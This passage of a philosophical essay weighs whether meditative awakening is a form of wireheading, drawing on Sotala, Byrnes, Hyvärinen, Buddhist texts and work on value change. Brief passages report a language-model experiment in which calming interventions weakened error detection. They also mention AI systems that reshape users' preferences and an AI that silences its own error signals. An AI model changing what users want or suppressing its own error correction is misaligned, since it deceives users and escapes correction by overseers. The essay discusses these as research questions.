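One reader of Sotala's essay asked why a person who had distanced herself from pain should not also distance herself from her rotting teeth. He would say that he went to the dentist because he valued his health, but the only reason he could give for valuing it was that being unhealthy felt bad. If everything feels good to an enlightened person, she cannot give that reason, and perhaps has no reason to do anything.

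lsusr replied that you go because you have a toothache and your teeth will rot if you don't. Accepting the world as it is includes accepting that your teeth are rotting. This shows that an awakened person could have true beliefs about her teeth, but a true belief doesn't move anyone unless she also prefers one outcome to another.

According to Sotala, enlightened people still find pleasant things pleasant and unpleasant things unpleasant. They can go on preferring pleasant things while being fine with not always getting them. He compared this to choosing between two foods when you like one very slightly better. You ask for that one, but you are just as happy if the other arrives.

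The comparison is risky because few people would sit through an operation for a very slight preference. The effect on people's choices depends on whether practice weakens all preferences equally. Suppose the woman values a sound tooth at 10 and dreads the dentist's chair at 2. If practice divides both numbers by ten, she weighs 1 against 0.2 and still goes, but if it lowers only the value of the tooth, to 1, her dread outweighs it and she stays at home. So preferences can become mild without changing what a person chooses, provided that her dislike of effort and discomfort becomes mild as well. Sotala's claim is mainly about how disappointed she would be afterwards, which is a separate matter.

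During a few hours without craving, reached through meditation, he stood under the coldest shower he could run. He gasped, his heart raced and the cold felt strongly unpleasant, but the unpleasantness didn't compel him to do anything. He got out because the thought arose that staying might be unhealthy. So the alarm still worked and he still acted sensibly, though he says he may misremember the details, and a few hours can't show how someone would live for years in that condition.

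The reader pressed Sotala on where preferences come from if not from feelings. He answered that feelings usually come after preferences. Losing something important makes a person sad because she already valued it. He admitted that a full answer would need a complete theory of human motivation, which he didn't have.

### Is craving a separate system?

Sotala's theory requires that craving can end while other motivation remains. Byrnes doubted this in a discussion of the essay. He pointed out that we weigh the unpleasant thought of the dentist against the attractive thought of healthy teeth, so the two seem to be the same sort of thing. He suggested that craving is ordinary motivation that has become so strong that we can't think clearly.

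He also offered an explanation for why people refuse to face facts. The brain learns from reward prediction errors, the differences between received and expected rewards. If you expect 10 and then accept that you will get 2, you take a penalty of 8 when you accept it. You can put off the penalty by refusing to accept that you will get less. Our knowledge of the world prevails over everyday wishes, but a strong enough wish can override it. This explanation doesn't require a special craving system.

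Sotala conceded that the difference might be one of degree, though it felt to him like a difference in kind. He had wondered whether craving might correspond to the "model-free" system, which repeats whatever has brought reward before, and other motivation to the "model-based" system, which works out consequences. But a 2011 brain-imaging study by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found signs of both kinds of evaluation in the same brain areas, which gives little support to a difference in kind.

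If Byrnes is right, meditation that weakens craving should weaken a person's strongest motive, whatever it is. That would be a relief to an addict, but it might also weaken a parent's love for a child.

lsusr divides the mind differently. One optimizer improves the brain's model of the world by reducing its prediction errors. The other is a reward system that learns from reinforcement, and it is "parasitic" on the first. Meditation shuts down the reward system, perhaps only temporarily, and the world model can then improve without interference. Of all the theories, this one puts meditation closest to tampering with reward, because the whole reward system goes quiet. It also leaves a gap. lsusr says that "preference-likes" survive when desire ends, but a system that only predicts the world has no obvious place to keep them. Such a system could make its predictions come true by sitting in a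 dark, silent room, an objection that philosophers often raise against predictive theories of the mind.

Another commenter proposed that meditation recalibrates the reward system. He imagined someone who equally wants a million dollars and a dragon in her garage. She can work towards the money with some hope of success but has almost no chance of getting a dragon. If her reward system were well adjusted, she would be much more troubled by lacking the money than by lacking the dragon. Instead, she is troubled by both and wastes effort as a result.

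Suppose, to illustrate how much she could lose this way, that the money and the dragon are each worth 100 to her. A year's work gives her a 30% chance of the money or a 0.1% chance of the dragon, and half the work gives half the chance. If she divides the year equally, her expected gain is 15 + 0.05 = 15.05. If she spends it all on the money, her expected gain is 30. On this theory, meditation quiets only her distress about the dragon. She would still build one if the technology arrived. Her utility function is unchanged, so a realistic agent would gladly accept the practice.

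Sotala's experience of pain fits this theory fairly well. He learned not to mind pains that he was sure were safe to ignore, such as those from a massage, or from a wasp sting once he had ruled out an allergic reaction. Pains that surprised him, or that he wasn't sure he should ignore, were as unpleasant as ever. A general numbing would have dulled those pains too. But the theory relies on the person's judgement of what is attainable. If she wrongly believes that her marriage is beyond repair, her distress about it will fade along with her distress about the dragon.

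The commenter's model resembles a later version of Sotala's own, in which one layer of the mind calculates expected value fairly well and a second gives far too much weight to especially good or bad outcomes. Sotala admitted that it seems odd for evolution to have produced a layer that only makes decisions worse. He guessed that it helps in conflicts, because other people may give in to someone they can't reason with. If so, a person who loses her craving might make better decisions when alone but get less out of a negotiation.

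### Awakening as a change in self-model

Byrnes's 2024 account of awakening, *[Intuitive self-models] 6. Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, hardly mentions craving. It covers "persistent non-symbolic experience" (PNSE), the researcher Jeffery Martin's label for lasting states that people call awakening or enlightenment. Byrnes has meditated for perhaps several hours in his life and offers his opinions with low confidence.

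Byrnes begins with how the brain explains its own behaviour. Most people feel that something inside them does the wanting and deciding, and that nothing else causes it to want what it wants. Byrnes calls this the Active Self and thinks it corresponds to nothing real. In insight meditation, people watch their intentions arise and notice that each has its own causes. Fewer and fewer thoughts then seem to come from the Active Self, until the brain no longer uses it to explain anything.

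People in this condition may say that they make no decisions and that life simply unfolds, yet some of Martin's interviewees held demanding jobs. Byrnes explains that energetic behaviour can continue without the Active Self. Most of us credit such behaviour to the Active Self, so we expect a stupor when someone reports losing it. Byrnes compares this to Julius Caesar, who believed that Jupiter made lightning. If a time traveller told him that Jupiter makes no lightning, Caesar would conclude that there was none.

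On Byrnes's account, equanimity is largely a side effect. The Active Self connects a person's awareness to thoughts about her goals, her body and what others think of her, and this connection lets those thoughts keep anxiety going. Without the connection, the anxiety fades. If Byrnes is right, awakening begins with the loss of a false belief, as when someone realizes that the snake she saw is a rope. But the true belief that replaces it can still have bad effects. Byrnes asks what anxiety is good for, and a person who used to prepare carefully because she worried about looking foolish may need another reason to prepare.

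He doesn't think awakened people's satisfaction proves that they chose well. Most of them are glad of the change, but if he brainwashed himself into caring only about paperclips, he would also be glad, and amazed that he had nearly missed it.

### Expecting 8 and receiving 5

None of these theories puts a number on suffering. Hyvärinen (2024), in *Painful intelligence*, does so with a single equation. Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, regards suffering as the result of an error signal, usually frustration at getting less than one expected:

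frustration = perceived (expected reward − obtained reward) × certainty × attention × number of times perceived

If the reward is larger than expected, frustration is zero. Certainty and attention each range from 0 to 1. Remembering or imagining the loss counts as perceiving it again.

Suppose a woman expects a holiday to be worth 8 and it turns out to be worth 5. If she is certain of the shortfall, gives it her full attention and perceives it once, her frustration is 3. If she goes over it three more times on the way home, the total is 4 × 3 = 12. Much of the relief that meditators report could come just from going over losses fewer times. Going over a loss can help a person learn from it, but the tenth time probably teaches them little more than the first nine did.

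She can remove the original shortfall of 3 in three ways. She can get more, for example by choosing a better hotel, so that she receives the 8 she expected. She can correct her expectation to 5. Or she can silence the error signal by reducing her attention to zero, so that the shortfall never registers.

She feels equally good after each of them, but they leave her in different positions for the next holiday:

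| | Frustration if 8 arrives | If 5 arrives | If 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She still expects 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| She expects 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| She has silenced the signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she obtained more and still expects 8, she will notice any shortfall. If she corrected her expectation, she will notice a holiday that is worse than usual. If she silenced the signal, it will be the same after a good holiday as after a terrible one, so she can no longer use it to judge the holiday. She would also lose information if she faked the reward, for instance with a drug that made a holiday worth 5 feel like 8.

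Correcting the expectation uses the error signal instead of suppressing it. In a simple learning rule, the new expectation equals the old one plus some fraction of the error. With a fraction of one half, an expectation of 8 falls to 6.5 after one holiday worth 5, to 5.75 after a second, and to about 5.4 after a third. Her frustration falls from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.75 because she has learned from it. If she silences the signal before it corrects her expectation, she goes on expecting 8 and booking the same hotel.

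Buddhist and Stoic exercises mostly aim to change expectations. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised anyone going to the public baths to picture the splashing, pushing and stealing beforehand. But expectations can be set too low. Hyvärinen suspects that the real aim of Buddhist practice may be to expect less than is objectively true, trading some accuracy for happiness. A woman who expected 0 would never be frustrated by any holiday, and she could still tell a good one from a bad one by how pleasantly it surprised her. But the same learning rule would raise her expectation to 2.5 after one holiday worth 5. To keep it at 0, she would have to ignore how good that holiday was, so she would be suppressing information after all.

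Hyvärinen considers the objection that very low expectations amount to depression. He answers that hardly anyone lowers their expectations that far and that most people in rich societies would be better off with fewer desires. He also thinks that a depressed person is frustrated partly because she believes she ought to be getting more out of life, whereas someone who expected nothing would have no such complaint. This explains why the two would feel different but not why they would behave differently, since by his own description an agent that expected no reward would stop pursuing goals. The Buddhist canon includes a case in which low expectations did harm. Several of the Buddha's disciples killed themselves after dwelling on the loathsomeness of the body, and he then changed what he taught.

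Hyvärinen responds to the objection that we need frustration in order to learn by arguing that much of it teaches us nothing useful, since evolution gave us desires that can't be satisfied. He also argues that error causes both learning and suffering, so in principle the brain could learn from an error without making it hurt. This matters for the wireheading charge because, in the equation, attention lowers frustration whether the person has stopped noticing the loss or has only stopped being upset by it. Sotala seems to have only stopped being upset in the shower, since he knew that the water was freezing.

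An experiment on a language model suggests that some ways of reducing frustration impair error correction and others don't. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly rejected a model's answers and had a judge score how frustrated its replies seemed. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised the score by 4.25 points, and additional training cut that rise by 1.78 points. Two other interventions lowered frustration about as much but made the model worse at correcting errors. One of them lowered the score by 2.11 points, but the model then caught only about 24% of planted errors, down from 40%. Whether or not the model felt anything, its calmer tone didn't indicate whether it could still find mistakes.

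### Wholesome desire and the counterfeit of equanimity

Buddhist texts use the word chanda, meaning desire or the willingness to act, for motivation that isn't craving. It appears in the standard definition of right effort, one part of the Buddha's eightfold path. The practitioner arouses chanda to abandon harmful states of mind and develop good ones.

In the Brāhmaṇa Sutta, a discourse in the Pali Canon, a brahmin named Uṇṇābha objects that nobody could get rid of desire by means of desire, because the task would never end. The Buddha's attendant Ānanda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park that day and whether the desire subsided once he got there, and Uṇṇābha says it did. In the discourse on the four noble truths, the Buddha describes craving (taṇhā) as finding delight now here, now there, so it moves on to something else instead of subsiding when a person gets what they wanted.

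The Pali vocabulary is less neat than some modern teachers make it. The term for sensual desire, an obstacle to meditation, also contains the word chanda, and Hyvärinen quotes an instruction in which the Buddha tells a monk to abandon desire (chanda) for whatever is impermanent. Since the word alone doesn't show which kind of desire is meant, a reader has to look at what the desire is for and whether it ends once its aim is achieved.

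Ānanda also doesn't say what an arahant wants after awakening. He says only that the arahant's desire for awakening subsides when he attains it, as Uṇṇābha's desire to go to the park subsided when he arrived. Mahāyāna Buddhists have an answer in the bodhisattva, who works to free everyone else from suffering. Hyvärinen allows in a footnote that the desire to free others may be a good one to keep.

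The texts also distinguish equanimity from false calm. The *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century Theravāda manual, lists a "near enemy" for each of four good attitudes, meaning a fault that people easily mistake for it. The near enemy of equanimity is the indifference of someone who doesn't know what is going on. Neither an equanimous person nor an indifferent one reacts to faults or virtues, but the indifferent one hasn't noticed them. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment, which nobody would confuse with it.

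The manual bases this on an older discourse, the Saḷāyatanavibhaṅga Sutta, which contrasts the equanimity of a foolish person looking at something with that of a person who sees that the thing is impermanent and will disappoint. This is close to the difference between silencing an error signal and noticing it without being upset. Critics can check for the second kind of equanimity, since a person who has it should be able to describe what is wrong with her tooth or her marriage when asked.

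### What Sotala concedes

Sotala largely agrees with his critics that knowing about a problem is not the same as fixing it. Discomfort provides automatic feedback because it tends to accompany things that harm a person's goals. It is an imperfect guide, and someone who cares only about avoiding it will neglect her real goals. But Sotala thinks that someone who becomes very equanimous without developing a replacement for this feedback falls into the opposite failure of not responding to the harm that discomfort signals.

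Sotala wrote that expert meditators have sometimes ignored extreme pain that should have sent them to a doctor. When a reader asked for examples, another reader could offer only one anecdote, about the teacher Culadasa, so it is unclear how often this happens. Sotala's other examples are more ordinary. A person far along the path who becomes depressed may think "oh, depression, why not" and never look into it. If she gets irrationally angry with someone, she may be equally relaxed about the harm she is doing, unless something other than craving strongly motivates her to stop.

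The reader who had asked about the dentist eventually said his basic fear was that meditation might take away the desire to become better. Sotala agreed that it might. He also accepted that awakening could let a murderer suffer less and keep murdering, and he mentioned that samurai had meditated to fight well and fear death less. Losing craving gives a person no new values and leaves her underlying motives in place. Sotala suspects that this is why Buddhists consider moral training at least as important as meditation.

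Sometimes there may not be much motivation left when craving ends. The two discussed a man who had reached stream-entry, the first stage of awakening, and then apparently did nothing for several years without minding. Sotala replied that the man later found new motives and became very active. Sotala had gone through something similar when he got rid of an anxiety that had driven most of his habits, and for a time didn't know what to do with his days. lsusr admits that people who want to change something specific in the world often benefit from being "a tangled ball of tension" and may prefer to stay that way.

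When asked about his own productivity, Sotala guessed that meditation had made no net difference but that work felt more pleasant. That is a modest result for someone who has lost a source of bias, and it suggests that a loss of urgency may have offset any gain in clear thinking.

### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about how an awakened person will behave:

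| What practice changes | What she should do differently |
|---|---|
| It weakens a layer that resists unpleasant feelings | She faces bad news and books the dentist sooner, but may drift where craving was her only motive |
| It reduces very strong wants to ordinary ones | She engages in less wishful thinking, and puts less effort into whatever she wanted most |
| It shuts down the reward system | She keeps her old skills but is slow to learn from new rewards and penalties |
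| It recalibrates distress to what is attainable | She gives up hopeless projects and returns to them if the odds improve |
| It removes the idea of an inner self that acts | She pursues much the same goals with less worry about herself |
| It silences the error signal | She feels fine, repeats her mistakes and misses symptoms |

A good test of these theories would put someone whose craving has ended in an unfamiliar situation that slowly goes wrong, such as a new job in which small errors build up. A toothache wouldn't distinguish most of the theories, since she could book the appointment out of habit. If she corrects the errors at work as quickly as other people do, her error signal and reward-based learning are probably intact. If she can list the errors accurately but leaves them alone, she has the problem that Sotala concedes. If she is surprised to hear about them, her calm is the kind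 that the *Visuddhimagga* warns against.

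## Philosophical tests for a change of values

Even a complete account of what practice does to someone's motivation would not settle whether the change was for the better. A change is a correction if it makes a person's responses better fit the facts or the things she most cares about, as when someone stops panicking at harmless spiders. It is a corruption if it makes them fit worse, and neutral if it does neither, like Byrnes's possible switch from chocolate ice cream to strawberry.

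People who argue about awakening rely on four tests to tell these apart, often without spelling them out:

- whether the person approved of the change beforehand;
- whether she approves of it afterwards;
- whether it came about in an acceptable way;
- whether her responses still depend on what is happening around her.

Suppose a nurse who wants to suffer less is considering either several years of meditation, which she hopes will end her craving, or a brain electrode that would keep her delighted whatever happened. The electrode is clearly wireheading, so a test that it passes can't show that awakening isn't wireheading.

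### Approval beforehand

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known example of an offer that people refuse in advance. In his 1989 version, the machine gives you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and you forget that you plugged in. Dan Weijers asked people about an earlier version, in which they would plug in for two years at a time, and 84% refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. The nurse would probably refuse the electrode for similar reasons. But if she has sought out a meditation teacher, she presumably approves of awakening, at least as she imagines it.

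But the results depend on who is choosing. According to the encyclopedia, someone with chronic pain or depression might reasonably plug in. If the nurse were severely depressed, she might think hard about the electrode and accept it, and the electrode would then pass. Someone with no interest in peace of mind would refuse awakening, but that refusal wouldn't make awakening harmful.

People may also refuse the machine simply because they prefer the way things are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version of the question, only 13% chose reality. His samples were small, but Weijers later found something similar with a better design. He asked what a stranger should do if she had already spent half her life in the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and 55% chose pleasure over reality.

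The nurse can also know only so much in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change what a person values in ways she can't foresee. Choosing such an experience may look irrational by her old values but obviously right by her new ones. If she always sided with the old values, she would never make such a change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this as a problem for AI assistants, since an assistant that held its user to her current values might keep her from experiences that often change people's values.

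The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that a person can rationally work towards a value she only partly understands. The nurse may have felt an unfamiliar calm for ten minutes on a retreat and suspect that there is more to it. On Callard's view, that suspicion is a reason to keep exploring. Having such a reason is still far from approving of whatever she will have become in ten years.

### Approval afterwards

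The nurse with the electrode would be glad of her decision, just as Byrnes would be glad after brainwashing himself to care only about paperclips. We therefore can't use later approval to distinguish her from a contented meditator. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems. Developers who measure success only by how well a system satisfies users' expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

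Regret would be more informative than gladness. The electrode should remove regret, so a long-term meditator who says she lost something important through practice can at least still judge it. But even regret can mislead, since people who have just given up drinking may regret that too. Timing also matters for gladness. In a discussion of lsusr's own awakening, another meditator warned that soon after the event people overestimate how much they have changed, and that they need a few years to see it in proportion.

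Requiring approval both before and after the change doesn't solve the problem, because the depressed nurse accepted the electrode beforehand and would be delighted with it afterwards. Her case seems wrong because the current itself produces the later approval, which suggests looking at how a change produces approval.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. She calls a change legitimate if the process behind it is acceptable, much as political philosophers ask whether a government came to power properly. She avoids judging the new values themselves because it is unclear whether to judge them by the old standard or the new one.

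Her examples all end with someone who loves jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert but has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system supplied one video after another.

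Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She looks at how far each person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced them, but the system served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to people whose moral judgements change over time. An AI should follow a change that reflects better-formed preferences, but it may be right to ignore a change caused by the person no longer considering all the information.

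Meditation usually resembles Daniel's case. The nurse can stop after any session, and she has the same kind of inkling that he had. A monastery is less clear-cut because, like a cult, it cuts people off from ordinary life. One contributor to *Rationality and spirituality summary and open thread*, a LessWrong discussion, spent three months in one where every day was the same and included six hours of sitting, but this person went willingly and left.

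The electrode looks more like Elsa's case, even if the nurse controls the switch. Olds's rat controlled its own lever, and that didn't make it free in any sense Ammann would care about. But the nurse could proceed carefully, using the electrode for an hour a week, spending the other days without it, talking to a doctor and increasing the dose only when she still wanted to. Every step could be her own decision, and she might still end up delighted and indifferent to her patients. This would largely satisfy Ammann's criterion, because the criterion concerns only how a person arrives at her values.

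### Objections to Ammann's criterion

A commenter on Ammann's essay called the cult a poor example, since cults are bad at keeping members and a retention rate of 1% counts as good for one. He also thought that people change their values whenever they join a new social group. In his view, they first pretend to share the group's values, find that others notice the pretense, and end up holding the values sincerely. He thought this happens without very conscious direction and saw little harm in it.

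The same commenter then looked for a better rule, and each attempt ran into a counterexample:

1. A change is illegitimate if something gets inside the skull and rearranges it, as an iron rod or heroin does. But antidepressants also do this, and they help people.
2. Perhaps the person has to take the substance voluntarily. But someone might willingly take an antidepressant and, through a rare reaction, develop schizophrenia.
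3. Perhaps the change has to be one that she could foresee and accept. But suppose a pill pays a million dollars and makes her 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking one makes her more willing to take the next.
4. Perhaps she could sign a contract that restricts her future self. But she would then be knowingly creating a person who objected to the contract, and he didn't know whether that was legitimate.

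The first rule would reject the electrode and accept meditation because meditation doesn't require putting anything in the skull. That seems the wrong reason to prefer meditation. If a drug and a retreat had exactly the same effect on how the nurse treated her patients, it would hardly matter that only the drug had crossed a physical boundary.

Another commenter objected that some good changes can't be interrupted, like crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. If a person wants to cross, and would still want to if she were wiser and better informed, it may not matter that she can't turn back. Some Buddhists similarly say of their path that it is better not to begin but, once begun, better to finish. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive, but she doubted that everyone has a single wiser self and pointed out that nobody can consult it. She accepts that her standard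 will sometimes rule out good outcomes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone on Earth against war, unless people could back out.

### The fox and the Buddhist

Self-determination is also hard to assess because people can change their values without noticing. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it can't have them, and it isn't aware of the change. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wishes to suit them.

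In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton connects character planning with Stoic and Buddhist practice. Someone who wants her desires to fit the world, and trains them accordingly, seems to him perfectly rational. "But the fox is no Buddhist," he adds. The fox also falsely believes that the grapes are sour, whereas a Buddhist could admit that they are sweet and not mind going without.

The two are difficult to tell apart from their preferences alone. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three different ways of drawing the line in Elster's book and rejects them all:

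- Adaptation is a causal process. But so is character planning, unless it escapes the laws of nature.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the way people come to want food or sleep, and nobody objects to that.
- In character planning, a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer, shapes the others. But a woman raised to obey her husband may want to be free of her reluctance to wash the dishes, and that higher-order wish may itself be the product of brainwashing.

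The third objection matters for meditators because the wish to be free of desire is a higher-order preference, and a student may have absorbed it from a teacher or community as thoroughly as the wife absorbed obedience.

Ben Colburn argues that an influence undermines autonomy when it has to stay hidden to work. He gives the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is delicious. If they learned the real reason, they would have to find another reason to want ice cream or treat the desire as an intrusion. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour while knowing that it thinks so only because they are out of reach.

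Two men might both say that they no longer care about romance. One trained for years to loosen his attachment to it and can explain how. The other took up Buddhism after a string of rejections and tells everyone that relationships are an illusion. If the second man admitted that the rejections were his only reason, he would probably give up his view. The first man is already open about how he changed, so on Colburn's account his change is character planning.

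The electrode passes this test too. The nurse knows that the current causes her delight, and knowing this doesn't spoil the effect. The influence would be hidden only if the current led her to think that, say, her dull job had become fascinating. Colburn treats openness as necessary for independence but doesn't settle whether it is enough. He also mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that character planning is hard to distinguish from self-abnegation. A prisoner might consciously get rid of every desire that his cell frustrates. His reasons would be in the open, but many people would find the result troubling.

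Elster is also cautious about character planning because he came to see "hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul". Some states come about only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and letting go of craving may be similar. If so, the nurse can choose to practise but can't directly choose the outcome, and she has less control than the comparison with Daniel suggests.

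Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few philosophers dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, because people have to scale back some of their hopes. But it is dangerous to treat the resulting satisfaction as proof that all is well, because if people can adapt to anything, then whatever others do to them will satisfy them. Elster thinks the fox in the sour grapes fable would still have been better off with the grapes. Similarly, a contented meditator in an unsafe job would be better off in a safe one, and her equanimity would not give her employer a reason to leave the job unsafe.

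### Contact with reality and freedom from distress

The remaining test is whether a person's responses still vary with what they are about. This is the test that the electrode seems to fail, since the nurse would be equally delighted whether her patients recovered or died.

People in the experience machine have false beliefs about where they are, feelings unrelated to their situation, and no effect on the world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, separated some of these losses by offering people a pill that makes life feel wonderful but leaves perception alone. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the difference partly to pills being more familiar, but mainly to the pill being less of a threat to people's relationship with reality. People who take the pill give up affective appropriateness,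 or having feelings that suit the situation.

The nurse's electrode resembles the pill more than the machine, so people may object to it less than the machine results suggest. Awakening, as meditators describe it, would take away even less. The awakened nurse loses her distress but stays in contact with the facts. Like lsusr's doctor, she does her best for a dying patient and may feel sad, but doesn't suffer.

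Whether a nurse who never grieves is in full contact with reality depends on what emotions are for. *Experience Machine* (2016), by Ben Bramble, quotes Nozick as wanting, among other things, to focus on external reality with one's "beliefs, evaluations, and emotions". If grief is part of seeing a death for what it is, the nurse has lost touch with something, however accurate her beliefs are, but if grief is a painful side effect of caring, she has lost nothing of value.

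Some meditators think practice improves tracking. A participant in *Enlightenment AMA* describes suffering as a signal of something like a prediction error, and says meditation reduces suffering by fixing the errors. On this view, the signal stops for the same reason a smoke alarm stops when someone puts out the fire.

A reader of Sotala's essays took the opposite view and gave up meditating because of it. The teachers he had followed presented enlightenment as the discovery that existence is benevolent. He thought no world containing torture could be good, so their peace had to be a delusion. Sotala replied that the insight, properly understood, is not about the outside world. He argued that the mind itself computes a person's wellbeing, so she can admit that the world is quite bad and be happy anyway. He added that good and bad are also labels the mind computes, and that seeing this may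 relieve the distress of living in a bad world.

Sotala's reply clears the meditator of holding a false belief, but it makes the tracking test harder to apply. If events aren't good or bad in themselves, an evaluative response can be accurate only relative to something the person cares about. The nurse's sadness tracks her patients' welfare because she cares about it. If she stopped caring, her calm would fit her new values. Robert Wright, who wrote *Why Buddhism Is True*, hopes that truth, morality and happiness can align, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, he also takes seriously the danger of ending up with no values.

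A response can also track something accurately and still reflect bad values. A sadist's pleasure may follow other people's pain precisely, and a treatment that broke the connection would improve him. Some responses are also safe to lose for a while. An anaesthetic stops a patient from registering the surgeon's knife, but it corrupts nothing, because other people are monitoring the patient's body. So before counting a lost response as damage, a critic needs to know what it tracked, whether that was worth tracking, and whether anything else now tracks it.

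### Freedom from craving as the goal

Suppose the awakened nurse passes all four tests and the only remaining question is whether her life is better for her. The answer depends on what wellbeing is. In *Tranquilism* (2017), Lukas Gloor defends a theory that favours awakening more than most theories do. He holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for it to change. Hedonists, who identify wellbeing with pleasure, rank experiences from bad through neutral to good, whereas Gloor ranks them from perfect downward.

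Gloor asks you to imagine lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. A minute's walk through the cold would lead to two hours of the greatest pleasure you have ever had, after which you would forget all about it. He thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed, and that you would have a problem only if you began to crave the pleasure. He makes a similar point about someone absorbed in eating potatoes. An outsider may know that pizza would have been more pleasant, but the person eating isn't missing anything.

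In this theory, Gloor treats freedom from craving as one of the things worth having for its own sake. Critics who make the charge of wireheading assume instead that it is like a gauge, useful only when it accurately measures something else. If Gloor is right, a meditator who became free from craving would have achieved part of her aim in life, just as the parent who values calm for its own sake gains something from practice.

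But some states that few people would call awakening also rank high under Gloor's theory. He extends it to unconsciousness, which contains no craving and so ranks with the deepest peace. A state without craving would rank equally high whether it came from an electrode or decades of practice. The condition of a brain-damaged patient with no drive to act would rank as high too, if he were truly untroubled. Gloor distinguishes this from the apathy of depression, in which people lack the will to change anything but still urgently want to feel different. The lever-pressing rat would rank low because it seems to have constantly wanted more current.

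| Theory of wellbeing | Permanent delight from an electrode | Awakening with perception and preferences intact | Dreamless sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure counts | The best life available | Good if calm is pleasant, but worse than the electrode | Neutral |
| Only freedom from craving counts | Perfect if no craving is left | Perfect whenever craving is absent | Perfect |
| Getting what one wants counts | Good only if her wishes really come true | Good if her remaining wishes come true | Depends on what happens meanwhile |
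| Contact with reality counts too | Poor | Good, unless fitting emotions include distress | Poor |

Gloor offers tranquilism as an account of experiences, to combine with other things that matter, such as a person's goals, so he doesn't recommend sleeping through life. When critics bring up the joy of holding a newborn child, he answers that much of its appeal comes from its meaning in a person's life, and that people would find the joy less attractive if it rested on fake memories. On this view, the nurse can object to the electrode on behalf of her patients, because she wants them to be well, not merely to believe they are. Her objection depends on her goals, since tranquilism alone gives no grounds for it.

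The monastery resident in the LessWrong discussion reached a similar view without Gloor's qualification, that happiness is only the absence of dissonance between the parts of the mind. The resident claimed that reducing dissonance makes people more rational only to the extent that they preserve their utility function, but also said that the utility function is itself a cause of dissonance. Anyone who consistently tried to eliminate dissonance would therefore have a reason to give up her goals.

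### Conflicting values as a reason to change

A person whose values were consistent would have no reason of her own to change them. In the same LessWrong discussion, someone who had meditated since the age of about 19 argued that this doesn't apply to ordinary people, because their values conflict. The writer had once believed that moral principles followed from self-evident axioms and that anyone who worked them out would obey them, but years of practice led the writer to doubt this. The writer had seen approval as a way of checking whether actions were good, but came to realize that they wanted it for its own sake. The writer concluded that it can make sense for people who see such conflicts to change their values, and that meditation may be a way to do it.

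Decision theorists use a standard example to show how conflicting preferences can cost a person money. Suppose the nurse prefers a quiet evening to a party, a party to overtime, and overtime to a quiet evening. If she would pay a dollar for each improvement, someone could lead her from the quiet evening to overtime, then to the party, and then back to the quiet evening. She would be back where she started and three dollars poorer. Since she also prefers to keep her money, she has a reason to revise her preferences.

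However, reversing any one of the three preferences would break the circle, and the conflict alone doesn't determine which one she should revise. Losing all three would also break it, since a person who doesn't care how she spends the evening will never pay to change her plans. The electrode could make her consistent in that way within an hour. The argument shows that refusing every change isn't a neutral policy for someone with conflicting values, but it gives awakening no advantage over wireheading unless meditative practice resolves conflicts in favour of what she cares about more.

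Another meditator in these discussions feared gradually losing his values, but he feared holding values based on confused thinking even more. As a safeguard, he learned only from people who seemed to share his values. This protects him from some bad influences, but it also keeps him away from anyone who could show him that his values were mistaken.

### Values that harden

The reader who worried that meditation might remove the desire to become better also told Sotala that enlightenment would make values harder to change, because an enlightened person is more likely to be fine with who she is. Someone who feels bad about her selfishness has a reason to work on it. But if meditation ends the bad feeling before she changes, she may stay selfish.

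Sotala didn't know whether reducing craving would make people more or less likely to revise their values. People with less craving cling less to values that need revising, but they may also lose the cravings that used to drive revision. He had found it easier to change his own values as his practice deepened. He also wondered whether people ever change their deepest values or only find better ways of pursuing them. lsusr offers a small piece of evidence that guilt can survive awakening. Some time after a first awakening, lsusr noticed that guilt about eating factory-farmed meat was disrupting concentration and had to stop eating it to make progress. Because lsusr's motive was to reach a jhāna, the case is better evidence of a lasting conscience than of a change in values.

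If values do become fixed, it matters what a person is like when she begins meditating. The nurse would do well to examine how she treats people before she becomes comfortable with it. The order would also matter for an AI system that could reduce its own error signals, since any flaw it hadn't corrected before doing so might become permanent.

### Evidence before an irreversible step

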